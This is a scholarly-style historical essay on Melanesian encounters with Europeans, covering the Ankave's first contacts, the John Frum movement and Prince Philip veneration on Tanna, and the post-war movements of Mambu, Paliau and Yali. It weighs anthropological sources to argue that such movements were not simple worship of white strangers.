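The Ankave are a people of fewer than a thousand in three steep valleys south of the central Highlands. Some told Bonnemère and Lemonnier, who worked with them from the 1980s, that Europeans were the dead coming back, because their skin was as pale as that of corpses rubbed with clay. Others said Europeans looked like bush spirits and not at all like the recent dead. But the names people used for them simply meant "strangers" or "people from elsewhere". One woman remembered that the visitors were tall, and that they ate only the meat of a pig and threw away the fat, skin and bones.

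The first patrol reached the Ankave in December 1937. By their account, somebody stole a machete, and the patrol shot the first man it met, who was not the thief. His brother then put an arrow through a policeman's eye. The second patrol, in 1951, took sugarcane and shot a pig. Its officer noted that "people were not very enthusiastic about us". In 1970, when another officer made what his superiors regarded as the first non-punitive patrol, some fifty adults told him they had never seen a European up close. All the men among them had watched earlier patrols from hiding.

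Officials could misread even a simple incident. In 1967 an Ankave man working in his garden turned, saw a party of carriers and shot one of them in the chest. The patrol officer attributed the shooting to fear. According to the Ankave, the man had recognized the carrier, who had raped his wife. Police searched for the shooter for twenty days, burning houses and gardens along the way, but never caught him.

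Decades later the Ankave still had little use for much of what the newcomers offered. They kept their initiations and food taboos, took no great interest in Christianity, and in 2002 were still cracking coffee beans between stones or with their teeth, though the neighboring Baruya had owned shelling machines since the 1970s. Bonnemère and Lemonnier think the violence of the first meetings is part of the reason, along with the small population and the remoteness of the valleys. The violence can't explain much by itself, since the people around Mount Hagen also saw relatives shot and went on to grow coffee for the world market. But the Ankave stopped making war on their neighbors as soon as officers showed them that rifles could shoot through their shields. They soon learned to call in the police against each other, and within a few years the men of one valley had brought policemen to burn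 houses and rape women in the next.

When sickness killed 23 adults in the late 1960s, the Ankave blamed sorcerers in the next valley rather than the strangers, although the anthropologists think it was influenza that had spread from outside. Even after powerful newcomers arrived, people still explained their misfortunes mainly by their neighbors' actions.

Their memories have also shifted, which is a reason for caution about relying on old people's recollections. In 1965 an aircraft dropped supplies for a patrol, and bags of cowrie shells burst over the clearing. In the 1980s elderly people told the anthropologists about the theft, the shooting and the arrow, and as late as 1990 one man warned another not to talk about them in case the whites took revenge. By 2002 the young people had heard only about the shells.

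## John Frum and Prince Philip on Tanna, 1940 to 2026

Unlike the New Guinea highlanders, the people of Tanna, a volcanic island in the south of what is now Vanuatu, had dealt with Europeans since James Cook landed there in 1774. By the 1930s they had crewed sandalwood ships, worked on Queensland plantations and lived for a generation under missionaries. Surprise at unfamiliar strangers therefore can't explain the John Frum movement, probably the most famous of the so-called cargo cults, which began there at the end of that decade. The movement also began before American troops and their supplies arrived in 1942, though people often say the Americans inspired it. John Frum, a spirit who looked like a man, had appeared by 1940 at the latest, and his first message was about island custom, new money and the departure of the Europeans.

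### Tanna Law

Britain and France ruled the islands, then called the New Hebrides, as a joint "Condominium" from 1906 until 1980, but on Tanna the Presbyterian mission had established itself first. Gregory and Gregory's *John Frum*, based on fieldwork from 1976 and 1977, describes the mission's regime, known as Tanna Law. It banned dances, the exchange of brides between villages and kava drinking, for non-Christians as well as converts. Two island men, Yawis in the west and Kowkarey in the east, controlled the police, and prisoners broke stones for roads. Informants told the Gregorys that some prisoners died of exhaustion. Little documentation survives, so the claim rests on the memories of people who still resented Tanna Law half a century later. The first government agent gave the non-Christians some support, and the angry missionaries drove him out within two years. James Nicol, a marine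 engineer who took over in 1916, left their system alone.

In 1915 a forerunner of John Frum announced that a spirit had flown him over the island and given him a white stone and a bottle of the water of life. The stone was a marble and the bottle was a hospital vial, but people brought him gifts and began building him a house of worship. He had also said he knew where a large amount of money was buried, and when none appeared, they lost interest before finishing the building. In the 1920s and 1930s islanders sang the songs of a man named Yeru, who predicted that the Presbyterians would decline and that someone would come to help people keep their customs. A census of the island in early 1939 counted about 4,100 Christians and 1,660 others, though the mission doctor thought many of the converts were far from Christian.

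### The spirit at Green Point

Rumors of a spirit began in 1939. He appeared at dusk, when men drank their kava, in a clearing at Green Point, a traditionalist district in the southwest. According to the Gregorys' informants, he had a human shape but a strange face, spoke all languages and sometimes wore European clothes. At first he sometimes praised the government and the mission. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *John Frum Movement Timeline* (2022) describes pilgrims lining up at night to shake his hand and feel his flesh, though he sometimes faded away when they reached out. The organizers made sure to invite leading men from both of the island's old rival halves at the same time. One district stayed away but sent a small sweet banana, a food of the ancestors, and the spirit replied that he understood they agreed with him.

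Nicol first recorded the name in November 1940, while investigating a goat theft. Some men admitted that a mysterious being had asked for goat meat after his kava, and under pressure they called him John Frum. Nobody knows where the name came from. It may have been "John Broom", who would sweep the Europeans away, or it may be connected with *urumun*, the local word for a spirit medium. A third suggestion, "John from America", fits the popular story, but Nicol wrote the name down sixteen months before any American troops landed.

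The Gregorys think the man behind the spirit was Jack Kohu, who had grown up at Green Point and worked as a policeman in Port Vila, the colonial capital. In their reconstruction, he first put on a disguise as a prank, which got him a free chicken or two and then other people's goats, and the prank grew into a movement that he led with some skill. Officials at the time also assumed there was an impostor, and suspected he was trying to attract girlfriends. The case for Kohu is only plausible, because it depends on what people said decades later and on the date of his return from Port Vila. Some followers say John Frum was once human, and others say he was always a spirit.

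Patrick O'Reilly published the prophecies in 1949. As the World Religions and Spirituality Project summarizes them, John Frum announced at Green Point that:

1. Tanna would become flat and join up with the neighboring islands of Aneityum and Erromango.
2. Everyone would become young, and illness would disappear.
3. Nobody would need to work, because he would provide new money.
4. European missionaries, traders and officials would leave, and so would people from other islands.
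5. People must throw away their colonial money and go back to kava, dancing and polygamy.

The customs in the fifth item are part of what people in Vanuatu call *kastom*, from the English "custom". The word covers kava drinking, dance, exchanges of pigs and respect for ancestral spirits, and people usually invoke it to defend these practices against missions or governments.

Tabani (2009), in *Dreams of Unity, Traditions of Division*, cites O'Reilly for a further promise, that people would get back the goods that the ancestors of the whites had stolen from them in a mythical past. So Tanna had its own version of the stolen shipment, and cargo was part of the message. But it was one promise among several, and even the new money had a political purpose, as it was supposed to make the European traders leave. O'Reilly published after the Americans had come and gone, yet this list doesn't include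 them, which is a modest reason to think that it preserves the early message.

### Empty churches and full prisons

In April and May 1941 men began to drink kava openly, and many people spent all their European money, left their gardens and stopped working. On Sunday, May 11, only a handful of some 3,000 Presbyterian converts went to church, and many Catholics and Seventh-day Adventists stayed away too. Thousands of people were acting together on a spirit's authority to break with the Europeans.

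Nicol sent police to burn the houses at Green Point and arrest the men. They chained one man, Manehevi, naked to a tree as an example. Reinforcements arrived from Port Vila, and on June 1 they arrested Kohu and others. In July three spirits, the sons of John Frum, appeared to children at Ipikel, a village on Sulphur Bay in the east. The village had been a stronghold of Tanna Law, and ambitious young men there, including Nakomaha and Nampas, soon claimed to have the best connection with John Frum. This displeased the people of Green Point, but Sulphur Bay became the movement's headquarters.

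The government went on jailing and exiling followers until 1956, often for very little. Six men got ninety days' hard labor each for planting a man's pipe in a garden to make him look like a yam thief, because he had refused to join the movement. Another man got six months for sedition after saying that it was not good to work for Europeans and that John Frum would return at the end of the month. In 1947 officials banished fourteen men from Tanna, broke up two villages, and told the men's wives to remarry because they would never see their husbands again. The same year, Europeans were ordered not to discuss John Frum, above all with islanders.

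In October 1956 the British and French officials decided to regard the movement's beliefs as a religion. The Gregorys argue that repression had united the followers, who split into factions once it stopped. They are partly right, but the unity was never complete, since Green Point and Sulphur Bay were rivals by 1941 and the missions won back many people during the years of arrests. A more definite effect of the 1941 arrests, though unintended, was to put the movement's leaders in prison in Port Vila, where the Americans were about to land.

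### The Americans

American forces reached Port Vila in March 1942 and needed men to build roads, airfields and supply depots. The authorities released the Tannese prisoners to help, and two boatloads of other men from Tanna joined them. The men earned six dollars a month, more than they had ever received and more than the British and French wanted the Americans to pay. The Gregorys describe the ships, aircraft and supplies as a magical sight to the men, and stress that the Americans mixed with them easily and that some of the soldiers were black.

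This is as close as Tanna came to the scene in the popular claim, but the prisoners already had an explanation for the ships. John Frum had come to them as a spirit and told them to watch for a sign, and they took the troopships to be the sign. The Americans' arrival added to his reputation. His spokesmen may have predicted in 1941 that Americans would help, though the World Religions and Spirituality Project reports this cautiously, from a book published in 1974.

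The American military did not act much like an ally of the John Frum movement. It investigated whether John Frum was a Japanese spy, and in October 1943 American officers accompanied the New Hebrides Defense Force to Tanna to arrest a leader named Neloiag and dozens of his followers, who were clearing an airfield. That airfield is the closest the movement's early history comes to the bamboo airstrips of the popular image. The record does not include Neloiag's account of what he expected, but two months earlier a court had jailed three men for spreading the rumor that American troops would land at Sulphur Bay to help John Frum. If the rumor was true, an airfield for friendly aircraft made sense, and men from Tanna had recently helped the Americans build real ones.

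### The flags of 1957

Nakomaha and Nampas came home from detention in January 1957. On February 15 they raised what they called American flags at Sulphur Bay, though these were apparently red warning flags from wartime fuel dumps. Supporters later raised real American flags, and February 15 became the movement's annual holiday. Leaders wore old uniforms, and teams of men and boys with "USA" painted in red on their chests drilled with bamboo rifles. Smithsonian Magazine's *In John They Trust* describes one such parade, in which about forty barefoot men marched in perfect step past Chief Isaac Wan, the movement's leader, who wore a blue suit and a ceremonial sash.

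According to the doctrine of Sulphur Bay, John Frum was a friend of President Roosevelt, and the US Army would save the people of Tanna and their traditions from the Condominium. By raising the flag, the movement impressed its neighbors and claimed a powerful ally against the governments that had been locking up its leaders for sixteen years. Tabani, who began fieldwork on the island in 1994, thinks leaders repeatedly used the power of foreigners as a symbol to gain control over the island's own divisions.

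Much of the ritual did not come from the Americans. Friday became John Frum's sabbath, and people sang hymns to him and danced until Saturday morning. They prayed with flowers in front of red crosses, which may derive from military ambulances, but Tabani reports that the crosses stand for John's blood and commemorate followers who had been Presbyterians. Drilling on Tanna also predated the war, as former policemen had staged a drill show there in 1922. The founders' own district in the southwest never joined the Sulphur Bay branch and refused its new dances, guitar bands and hymns. A visitor who saw only Sulphur Bay could easily conclude that the movement was about America.

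Followers were devoted to John Frum, whom Isaac Wan called "our God, our Jesus". They reached him in dreams or through local prophets, almost all of them men. Nampas's daughter Lispet was an exception. For several decades she asked John Frum to cure people in return for flowers and a little money, and her popularity annoyed the male prophets. Followers spoke of Americans as brothers, and there is no sign that they worshipped the soldiers they had worked for.

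### Attenborough's question

David Attenborough landed on Tanna with a film crew in 1959 in search of a "mysterious cargo cult", and the BBC broadcast *Cargo Cult* the next year. He pressed Nampas to name the goods that people wanted, suggesting refrigerators, trucks and airplanes. Nampas looked perplexed and deflected the question. The World Religions and Spirituality Project treats Attenborough's questioning as typical of outsiders, who were more interested in the promised goods, while followers cared more about a future without illness, death and meddling foreigners.

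Attenborough did not invent the material promises, however. In his book about the trip, a leader tells him that John Frum will "bring plenty cargo" and that everyone will get everything he wants. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because Attenborough had asked a leading question and the man, who had come home from detention two years earlier, had reason to be careful with a white stranger. When Attenborough asked why people were still waiting after nineteen years, a follower replied that Christians had waited two thousand for Jesus.

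### What kind of movement it was

The French anthropologist Jean Guiart, who published the first intensive study of the movement in 1956, rejected the label "cargo cult" and called it "neo-pagan". Tabani (2021), in *Constructions of cultural (in-)compatibility*, summarizes the groups Guiart distinguished. Some ex-Christians had gone back to strict paganism, and others had taken up John Frum's new visions. Some Presbyterians had returned to customary rules, some Adventists had moved on to John Frum or the Catholics, and some pagans had left John Frum because they found the new rituals too exuberant. By this account, the islanders did not all share one belief. But "neo-pagan" still classes people by their distance from the church, and it doesn't fit well with a movement that had hymns, a sabbath and crosses.

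Guiart and Peter Worsley, whose survey of Melanesian movements appeared in 1957, also expected such movements to develop into modern nationalism. Tabani shows that on Tanna, John Frum supporters instead opposed the nationalists who wanted early independence, and the movement's religious side became more elaborate over the years.

The Gregorys see the movement as a strategy for taking the island back from the mission and the government. Their best evidence comes from their own fieldwork. French officials wanted their high commissioner to watch traditional dances at a village near the sea, and the dancers had agreed. Then the village leaders, known as big men, realized that if he came to their own village instead, a rival village loyal to the French would hear of it and lose face. They refused to dance anywhere else. The officials gave in, and the commissioner drove past the rival village on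 his way, but no official understood why the location mattered. The story is convincing evidence of such a strategy in 1976, but only indirect evidence of one in 1940. It also fits awkwardly with the Gregorys' theory that John Frum began as a prank, unless the strategy came later, which is roughly what they suggest.

Tabani gives more weight to belief. Almost everyone on Tanna now agrees that John Frum saved *kastom*, and Tabani calls this an invention, in the sense that islanders gave up some old customs and reshaped others while saving them. For example, the Gregorys noticed that once kava had become a sign of loyalty to John Frum, young men as well as old drank it, and at all hours.

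Followers deny that they are cargo cultists. In the 1970s they said John Frum had come to bring economic and political development, which officials were promoting at the time. By the 1980s they said he had come to save *kastom*, which national politicians had begun to celebrate. Because their explanation changed with the times, it can't settle what people believed in 1940. But the *kastom* explanation matches the fifth prophecy and the open kava drinking of 1941. It also accounts for the empty churches, which a desire for goods such as refrigerators does not explain.

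### A king, some members of parliament and a prophet

As independence approached in the 1970s, French officials courted John Frum supporters as a counterweight to the English-speaking Presbyterians who led the nationalists. During these years Antoine Fornelli, a Corsican who had fought for France in Indochina, declared himself King of Tanna and tried to get the John Frum groups to secede. He took the name of his movement, Four Corners, and its cross from the label on a tin of corned beef. The plan failed, which suggests that reverence for white strangers was weaker than the popular claim implies. After his arrest, Fornelli admitted that the idea had come from a French official. Tabani argues that the plan failed because French aims did not suit an organization made up of so many independent groups. John Frum followers did join a rebellion against the new state in 1980, but government forces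 put it down, and the movement faced official hostility until 1991.

The movement did better at elections. The John Frum party won one of the 39 seats in the last election before independence, in November 1979. The World Religions and Spirituality Project mentions a John Frum member of parliament elected in 1998. That member, Song Keasipai, first entered parliament in 1987, won five more elections up to 2004, and served as first deputy speaker from 1992 to 1995, according to the Parliament of Vanuatu's *Hon. Song Keasipai*. In February 2000 the prime minister, Barack Sope, once among the movement's fiercest opponents, came to Sulphur Bay for the annual holiday and told the crowd that their old leaders had talked of independence before any party did.

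Fred Nase, who had worked for years on Korean fishing boats, prophesied that the lake below the volcano would vanish. In May 2000, after heavy rain, the lake burst its bank and drained into the sea in one night, badly damaging the village at Sulphur Bay. Hundreds of people gathered there. Nase announced the end of the world, and within a short time between a quarter and a third of the island was following him. Until then, Tabani had thought of the John Frum movement as a spectacle on its way to becoming a tourist attraction. Nase's followers built a village called New Jerusalem on a ridge near the volcano and danced themselves into trances. He promised them food without work, and skins they could change like crabs so that they would never die. Local Presbyterian leaders had helped to promote him in the hope of winning back John Frum's followers, but they ended up adopting much of John Frum's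 religion. In May 2003 the police burned New Jerusalem in the largest police operation since independence.

The movement at Sulphur Bay split in three. Nase led one group, Isaac Wan took another to a new village, Lamakara, and the rest stayed. The factions then quarrelled over the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as well. Nase wanted to drop the American symbols because he saw America as attacking people who were only defending their *kastom*. Isaac Wan answered that America was still a friend, but that Satan had taken possession of President Bush. In his account, John Frum had lent some of his power to Osama bin Laden to free Bush, and only magic stones from Tanna could explain how one man had struck the United States and got away. This account shows little reverence for a superpower, since the power comes from Tanna and America is a friend who needs help.

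Isaac Wan died on November 7, 2021, and his sons succeeded him. Loop Vanuatu's report of his death quoted the president of Tanna's council of chiefs praising his leadership, but described the movement as a cargo cult waiting for an American serviceman to bring wealth. A shorter parade remains in the official calendar. The Vanuatu Tourism Office's *John Frum Festival* advertised the celebration of February 15, 2026, at Lamakara, with wooden guns, the American flag and grass airplanes, in expectation of John Frum's return with "cargo". The wording is nearly the same as in the office's *John Frum Day* listing for 2020, which also named Sulphur Bay, so it is poor evidence of what people at Lamakara now expect. The World Religions and Spirituality Project reported in 2022 that most supporters were not actively waiting for ships or planes. The party has also lost its old place in politics, and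 Wikipedia's *2025 Vanuatuan general election* lists no John Frum party among those that won seats that January.

### The prince and the pig

People in the hills of western Tanna became devoted to a living European, Prince Philip, the husband of Queen Elizabeth II. The story starts in 1966, when the villagers of Iounhanen gave a pig and some kava to Alexander Wilkie, the British resident commissioner. Wilkie died that August without giving anything in return, which left a debt under Tanna's rules of exchange.

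The Gregorys were there when a later commissioner, John Champion, came to talk about independence. The villagers' spokesman posed a riddle in Bislama, the country's Pidgin, which the British district agent could barely translate. The spokesman said that people had once given pigs and kava to a commissioner, and asked whether the present one knew about this, and whether he cared enough to find out. The agent was indifferent, but Champion went around afterwards asking what the question meant. In the Gregorys' account, it was about a debt, not Prince Philip.

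Prince Philip was part of the story by September 1978, when Champion visited Iounhanen. Philip had been to the New Hebrides in 1971 and 1974 but had never set foot on Tanna. Jack Naiva, a village leader, said that he had paddled out to the royal yacht at Port Vila in 1974 and seen the prince in a white uniform. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Prince Philip Timeline* (2021), Naiva and another leader, Tuk Nauau, asked for a return gift, preferably from Champion's boss in London, the prince. Champion obtained a signed photograph from Buckingham Palace and delivered it with five clay pipes. Nauau then carved a club for killing pigs and asked for a picture of the prince holding it, which the Palace sent.

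British officials had reasons to take trouble over the exchange. Independence was two years away, the French had the support of the John Frum movement, and Champion found these villagers "basically well-disposed to the British". The officials recruited a BBC photographer to film it, but he missed it. Champion's successor, Andrew Stuart, denied any political motive, though the World Religions and Spirituality Project considers doubts about his denial justified. The villagers came up with the idea of kinship with Philip themselves, but the officials supplied the photographs, the publicity and proof that the prince would answer.

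In the villagers' story, Philip was the son of a spirit who lives on the island's highest mountain, and he had gone abroad to marry a queen. This follows a common Melanesian myth in which one of two brothers leaves and the other stays. Some versions made him John Frum's brother, and some people identified him with John Frum. Champion heard that Philip would return to live on the volcano and rule over the villagers, and that old men would become young. The World Religions and Spirituality Project argues from this evidence that he was an island brother and "not a god", and blames journalists for the idea that he was one. That is a fair caution about the English word, but the villagers described him as the son of a mountain spirit, so they fairly clearly classed him as more than an ordinary man.

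There is less evidence of worship. The writer Matthew Baylis spent a month in Iounhanen in 2005 and was disappointed to find no special rites. "We don't sing songs to Prince Philip," Naiva told him, adding that such things were for Christians and John Frum people. The villagers worked in their gardens, drank kava and kept Philip in their hearts, and in return he sent photographs and letters. Naiva called this a road, the island term for a relationship along which gifts and visits can travel. There is no record of Philip giving these people an order, and they did not regard his wealth as sacred or stolen from them. They made requests of him, and he met several. In 2007 he received five men from Iakel, the neighboring village, at Buckingham Palace. They asked him whether the pawpaw was ripe yet, meaning whether he was ready to come home.

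Before 1978 the villages had been on the margins of both the church and the John Frum movement. The road later brought them television crews, a steady trade in tourists and, in Iakel's case, parts in *Tanna*, a film nominated for an Academy Award in 2017. They also quarrelled, because Iounhanen had found the prince but Iakel got most of the tourists.

Philip died on April 9, 2021. Followers killed pigs and drank kava to mourn him. Asia Times reported that the chiefs sent the Queen a message of comfort, saying that his soul would live on. It also reported that the people of Iakel did not yet know who their new spiritual leader would be. Journalists suggested Prince Charles, who had visited Port Vila in 2018 and accepted a walking stick from an Iounhanen man. Later in 2021, no firm story about Charles had appeared on the island. The villagers had been expecting Philip to come home, and they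 believed his spirit had now done so.

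## Fieldwork on the post-war movements, 1945 to 1974

The phrase "cargo cult" first appeared in print in November 1945, in a letter to the colonial news magazine *Pacific Islands Monthly*, four years after officials on Tanna began arresting John Frum's followers. Anthropologists soon took it up, and between 1956 and 1964 they published several long studies based on their own fieldwork. Three of the movements they described arose in Australian-ruled New Guinea and were led by Mambu, Paliau Maloat and Yali Singina. Many of the followers had worked for Europeans or seen foreign armies at war, so they knew far more about foreigners and their machines than the highlanders who met the Leahy brothers.

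### How the name caught on

Norris Mervyn Bird, who wrote the letter, was an old resident of the territories who feared that the war had unsettled New Guineans. He also blamed a more liberal colonial administration and the missions, whose teaching about equality gave villagers a sense of injustice. According to Lindstrom, he offered "cargo cult" as an alternative to "Vailala Madness". *Cargo Cult*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, quotes his description of a typical outbreak. A man reports that a long-dead relative has visited him and told him that the white man cunningly intercepts the ancestors' ships and steals their cargo. Bird treated the belief as an infection and did not ask whether villagers had any reason to feel cheated, but even in his hostile account nobody worships the white man.

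Lucy Mair and Ian Hogbin, who had lectured at an Australian army school for colonial administrators, brought the phrase "cargo cult" into anthropology. It had some advantages over "Vailala Madness", since it was not tied to one river, it described the movements as cults rather than madness, and it was alliterative. By 1952 the librarian Ida Leeson had found enough reports for a substantial bibliography. Scholars also applied the label to movements that had ended long before anyone coined it.

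### Mambu

Mambu was a Catholic convert and former plantation worker from Apingam, a village near Bogia on New Guinea's north coast. In the 1930s he prophesied that ancestral spirits inside the volcano on Manam Island were preparing cargo for his followers, who would no longer have to pay the colonial head tax. His followers expected tinned food, axes, bush knives, soap and cloth. They built sheds for the cargo near the cemeteries, put up temples with red flags, left the mission churches and stopped drying coconut to sell. They also took a second baptism, adopted European clothes and practiced ritual sex.

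The administration jailed Mambu for six months, but other prophets took up the message. Kenelm Burridge, who published his study in 1960, did his fieldwork after Mambu had disappeared in the Pacific War, so he knew of Mambu only from other people's stories. These stories are good evidence of what people still wanted from Mambu twenty years later, though not of what he preached in the 1930s.

### Paliau's New Way

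The evidence about Paliau is much better. Theodore Schwartz first went to the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea, in 1953 as an assistant to Margaret Mead, who had worked there in 1928. He kept going back until 1995. *Like Fire* (Schwartz and Smith 2021) draws on Schwartz's recordings of Paliau, Paliau's followers and people who wanted nothing to do with him.

Paliau came from Baluan, a small island about 25 miles south of Manus, the largest of the Admiralties. He told Schwartz that his parents had died when he was a small boy. As a youth he cooked for Chinese traders for two shillings a month, plus five pounds at the end of two years. When he came home, an older kinsman opened his box and gave the contents to relatives, as custom required, so Paliau was poor again. He came to detest the great feasts and exchanges that won men prestige. Later he joined the colonial police, and during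 the war he was in Rabaul under the Japanese. The Australians then held him there on war crimes charges for almost a year before dropping the case.

In 1944, American forces drove the Japanese out of the Admiralties and built a huge base next to Manus. Islanders saw black American soldiers handling powerful machines, and many concluded that black New Guineans could live as whites did. The Americans then left almost as suddenly as they had come. Many islanders took them as evidence of what people like themselves could do, although the popular claim would lead us to expect awe of a superior kind of being.

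Paliau came home in October 1946 with a program that his followers called the New Way. He told them to give up the feasts and limit marriage payments to a small sum of cash. Young men were to stay at home instead of working for whites, and villages were to pool their money for ships, stores and plantations. He wanted the Titan, who lived in houses on stilts over the lagoons, to move ashore and join the other peoples of Manus in larger villages. In each village he appointed a spokesman, usually a young man of little rank. He also knew how to attract attention. He arrived in one village with an empty canoe to show that he had come to talk, not trade. He forbade his first followers to tell outsiders what went on at his meetings, and the secrecy drew outsiders who wanted to find out.

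Followers of the New Way learned its theology as the "Long Story of God", which Tjamilo, a follower from the village of Bunai, recited to Schwartz in the 1950s. God creates Adam and Eve in a paradise where they need only think of a thing to have it, but they lose it by having sex. Jesus comes to put matters right, but the authorities who kill him forbid his apostles to take his real teaching to New Guinea. They write a disguised Bible for the missionaries to carry there instead. God then employs one foreign power after another to teach the New Guineans, and most do it badly. He dismisses the Germans because they use men like trucks, and turns against the Australians because they treat them like oxen. The Japanese kill too many people, and the Australians prevent the Americans from passing on what they know. So Jesus goes directly to Paliau in Rabaul.

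Followers told many versions of how Jesus had visited Paliau, first as an ox and then as a tall white-skinned man with a beard. When Schwartz asked him about the visit, Paliau denied it: "Who am I that Jesus should come to me?" Later he admitted that during his detention he had dreamed of an ox that became a white-skinned "Master" and told him not to worry about the trial. He sometimes called the stories exaggerated in private but did not correct them in public. Asked in 1965 which religions were true, he said that much of what Jesus taught had probably been lost, and that his own religion wasn't true either.

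Mead's *New Lives for Old* (1956) presents Paliau as a practical statesman who was building a modern culture by hard work. Schwartz and Smith think that she wanted an optimistic lesson for the world and played down whatever didn't fit it. The savings fund and the village meetings were real, but she was wrong to portray him as wholly secular. Paliau seems never to have doubted that God was behind his program, though he also knew that money had to be raised.

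### The Noise

In February 1947 a group from Ndriol, a village about forty miles from Baluan, came home with Paliau's teaching. Within days Wapei, an unmarried young man in the group, dreamed that Jesus would arrive on the coming Sunday with the dead of Ndriol and a cargo of planes, ships, bulldozers, money and tinned food. To prepare, people had to fast, sleep outdoors and destroy what they owned. They threw away the shell money and dogs' teeth used in the old exchanges, along with goods from the trade stores, and burned canoes they needed to fish and trade.

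No cargo came that Sunday, and Wapei said that Jesus had meant the next one. Villagers prayed for hours and began to tremble or convulse, which they called *guria* and took as a sign that God was near. Some saw the lights of aircraft or heard winches unloading an invisible ship. Wapei whipped people and struck the old village headman. When no cargo came on the second Sunday either, he told his brothers that the message was true but he had spoiled it. He asked them to kill him, and one of them split his skull.

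By then visitors from Mok, the village beside Baluan where Paliau had his earliest support, had left with the news, and in less than a week canoes carried it to several other villages. People there called the movement the Noise. In Bunai they threw their belongings into the sea after hearing about it secondhand. As far as Schwartz and Smith know, Paliau had never openly promised anything of the kind, but he did little to discourage such hopes, and his talk of a lost paradise and hints that he had much to reveal must have encouraged them.

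People believed the cargo had a sacred origin, and this led some of them to defy the government. Pita Tapo, from an inland village, announced that God wanted them to burn the census books and the hats that marked the government's village headmen. According to Tjamilo, an officer wrote a man's name and his dead father's in the census book each year, and the book then went to the center of the world, where the dead live with Jesus. There the father saw it and sent his son a shipment with both their names on the crate. But customs men in Australia, he said, broke open the crates and changed the labels. Tapo served thirteen months in jail for his part in the burning. The administration treated Paliau more gently, taking him to Port Moresby, the capital, to learn about government.

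### A party and a church

After the Noise, Paliau went back to organizing villages, and by the early 1950s he headed one of the territory's first elected local councils. When Mead's party arrived in 1953, they found houses in straight rows, a man in a necktie waiting on the beach, and the movement's own church. Mead left that December. A few months later Schwartz and his wife, Lenora Shargo, discovered that many of their neighbors in Bunai were consulting the dead almost every night, hoping to bring them back with cargo. They called it the Cemetery Cult because its followers had begun by reburying their relatives' bones. Paliau ended it at a public meeting.

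Smith records in *Cargo cults chance and conspiracy* that Paliau went on to serve two terms in the House of Assembly, the parliament that preceded independence. The movement became a political bloc called Makasol, and Paliau won a seat on the provincial council in 1979. Its church took the name Wind Nation. For years before Paliau died in 1991, some followers identified him with Jesus, and he did not correct them. When Smith visited in 2015, members denied that Wind Nation was a cargo cult. They said they were seeking true freedom, by which they meant freedom from hard work, illness, old age and death.

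### Yali and the five beliefs

Around Madang, on New Guinea's north coast, the best-known leader was Yali, whose story forms the last part of Peter Lawrence's history of the area. Lawrence (1964), in *Road belong cargo*, followed people's ideas about European goods from 1871 to 1950 and divided them into five successive beliefs:

1. From 1871 until about 1900, people took some of the first Europeans for gods and their goods for gifts from the gods.
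2. Until 1914, they considered Europeans human but said that one of two creator brothers, Kilibob and Manup, had made the cargo. He had offered the villagers' ancestors a choice between a rifle and a bow, and they had chosen the bow.
3. From 1914 to the early 1930s, they credited the Christian God. He had taken the cargo away from Noah's son Ham, their ancestor, for disrespecting his father, and baptism and good conduct would win it back.
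4. From the early 1930s through the war, they decided that the missionaries had hidden the real secret, and prophets identified God and Jesus with the two brothers.
5. From 1948 to 1950, people returned to the old gods. Some believed that Europeans had carried these gods away and learned from them how to get cargo.

Lawrence began his fieldwork in 1949, so he relied on old people's memories and on documents for most of this. His dates probably make people's thinking look more orderly than it was. The evidence for the myth of the brothers is stronger, because the myth outlived the period he studied. *Kulbob and Manub* (1994), a study of Karkar Island off the Madang coast, describes people still combining it with Christianity to explain their place in the world and to resist European control.

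Yali came from Sor, a village on the Rai Coast southeast of Madang. He served with the Australians in the war, including with the coast-watchers, who reported on Japanese movements from hidden posts. On a visit to Australia he saw factories, a museum and a zoo, and he understood officers there to be promising New Guineans a better life if they helped win the war. After the war he urged people to cooperate, keep their villages clean and work for economic development. The administration approved and had him speak against cargo prophets, but his audiences often took him for one. In 1947 he learned in Port Moresby that the government did not intend to keep the promise as he understood it, and he used his authority to support the old ceremonies.

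Yali's followers kept Tuesday as a holy day, when "flower girls" decorated ritual tables. The anthropologist Elfriede Hermann, quoted by Lindstrom, writes that Yali had ritual intercourse with these women, and that they then put the fluids in a bottle on a table, hoping the ancestors would make money appear in it. The administration jailed Yali in 1950. He later ran for the House of Assembly and lost, though his son James won election to the national parliament several times. Marauta's *1871 present day* contrasts Yali's movement, which had fixed offices and central rules, with the smaller cults around Madang, where leadership was improvised.

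### Miklouho-Maclay on the Rai Coast

Lawrence's first belief bears most directly on the popular claim. The Russian naturalist Miklouho-Maclay landed from a warship in September 1871 at Bongu, on the bay where, according to Leach, the Rai Coast begins. Devpolicy's *The New Guinea Diaries* describes him as planning to live for months among people who had never seen a white person. According to Lawrence, they took him for a god and thought his steel axes, cloth and beads also came from the gods.

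Maclay's diary supports part of this. He recorded that people called him the man from the moon. On a later stay, a man asked him whether he could die. Maclay handed him a spear and invited him to find out, but the man refused and others moved to protect Maclay. The question shows that people suspected he was more than human but were unsure. The diary is mostly about visiting, trading and looking after the sick, and does not describe a cult. Lawrence's informants were repeating what their parents and grandparents had said some eighty years earlier, and by 2010 the stories in Bongu had become largely legendary. Maclay therefore probably belongs with the strangers whom people saw as extraordinary and treated as useful neighbors.

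The Germans who followed him in the 1880s brought more of the same goods, but they also took land. According to Lawrence, people soon decided that the newcomers were enemies, whatever else they might be, and in 1904 men around Madang plotted to kill them.

### Work, ritual and the missing secret

Lawrence's explanation for these changing beliefs begins with gardening. People in southern Madang believed that a god had invented taro, as gods had invented pigs, canoes and dances. The god had taught their ancestors how to plant it and the secret names and spells that made it grow. Anyone could learn to use a digging stick, but a man became important by mastering the ritual, which people regarded as the only real knowledge. The encyclopedia entry *Lawrence, Peter* quotes the definition of religion he and Mervyn Meggitt adopted, which was the extension of social relationships into the unseen part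 of the cosmos. A god who received the proper ritual was under an obligation, like a trading partner who had accepted a pig.

Ships then arrived full of goods that no villager had ever seen a European make. Villagers reasoned that some god must have invented these goods too, and that the Europeans must know the ritual that persuaded him to send them. Europeans sat at desks, wrote letters and received ships without any obvious labor. When missionaries taught people to pray and no ships came, people naturally concluded that the missionaries had left out the important part of the ritual.

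So people could believe the cargo was sacred without revering the Europeans who had it, since the Europeans might just be men with better information. But during the third belief, thousands of people accepted baptism and gave up their ceremonies, and Lawrence thought the hope of cargo was a large part of the reason. This is probably the strongest example in Melanesia of people doing what newcomers asked because they believed the newcomers' wealth had a sacred origin. They did so for roughly two decades, but when the goods did not come, the same belief became a reason to accuse the missionaries of fraud.

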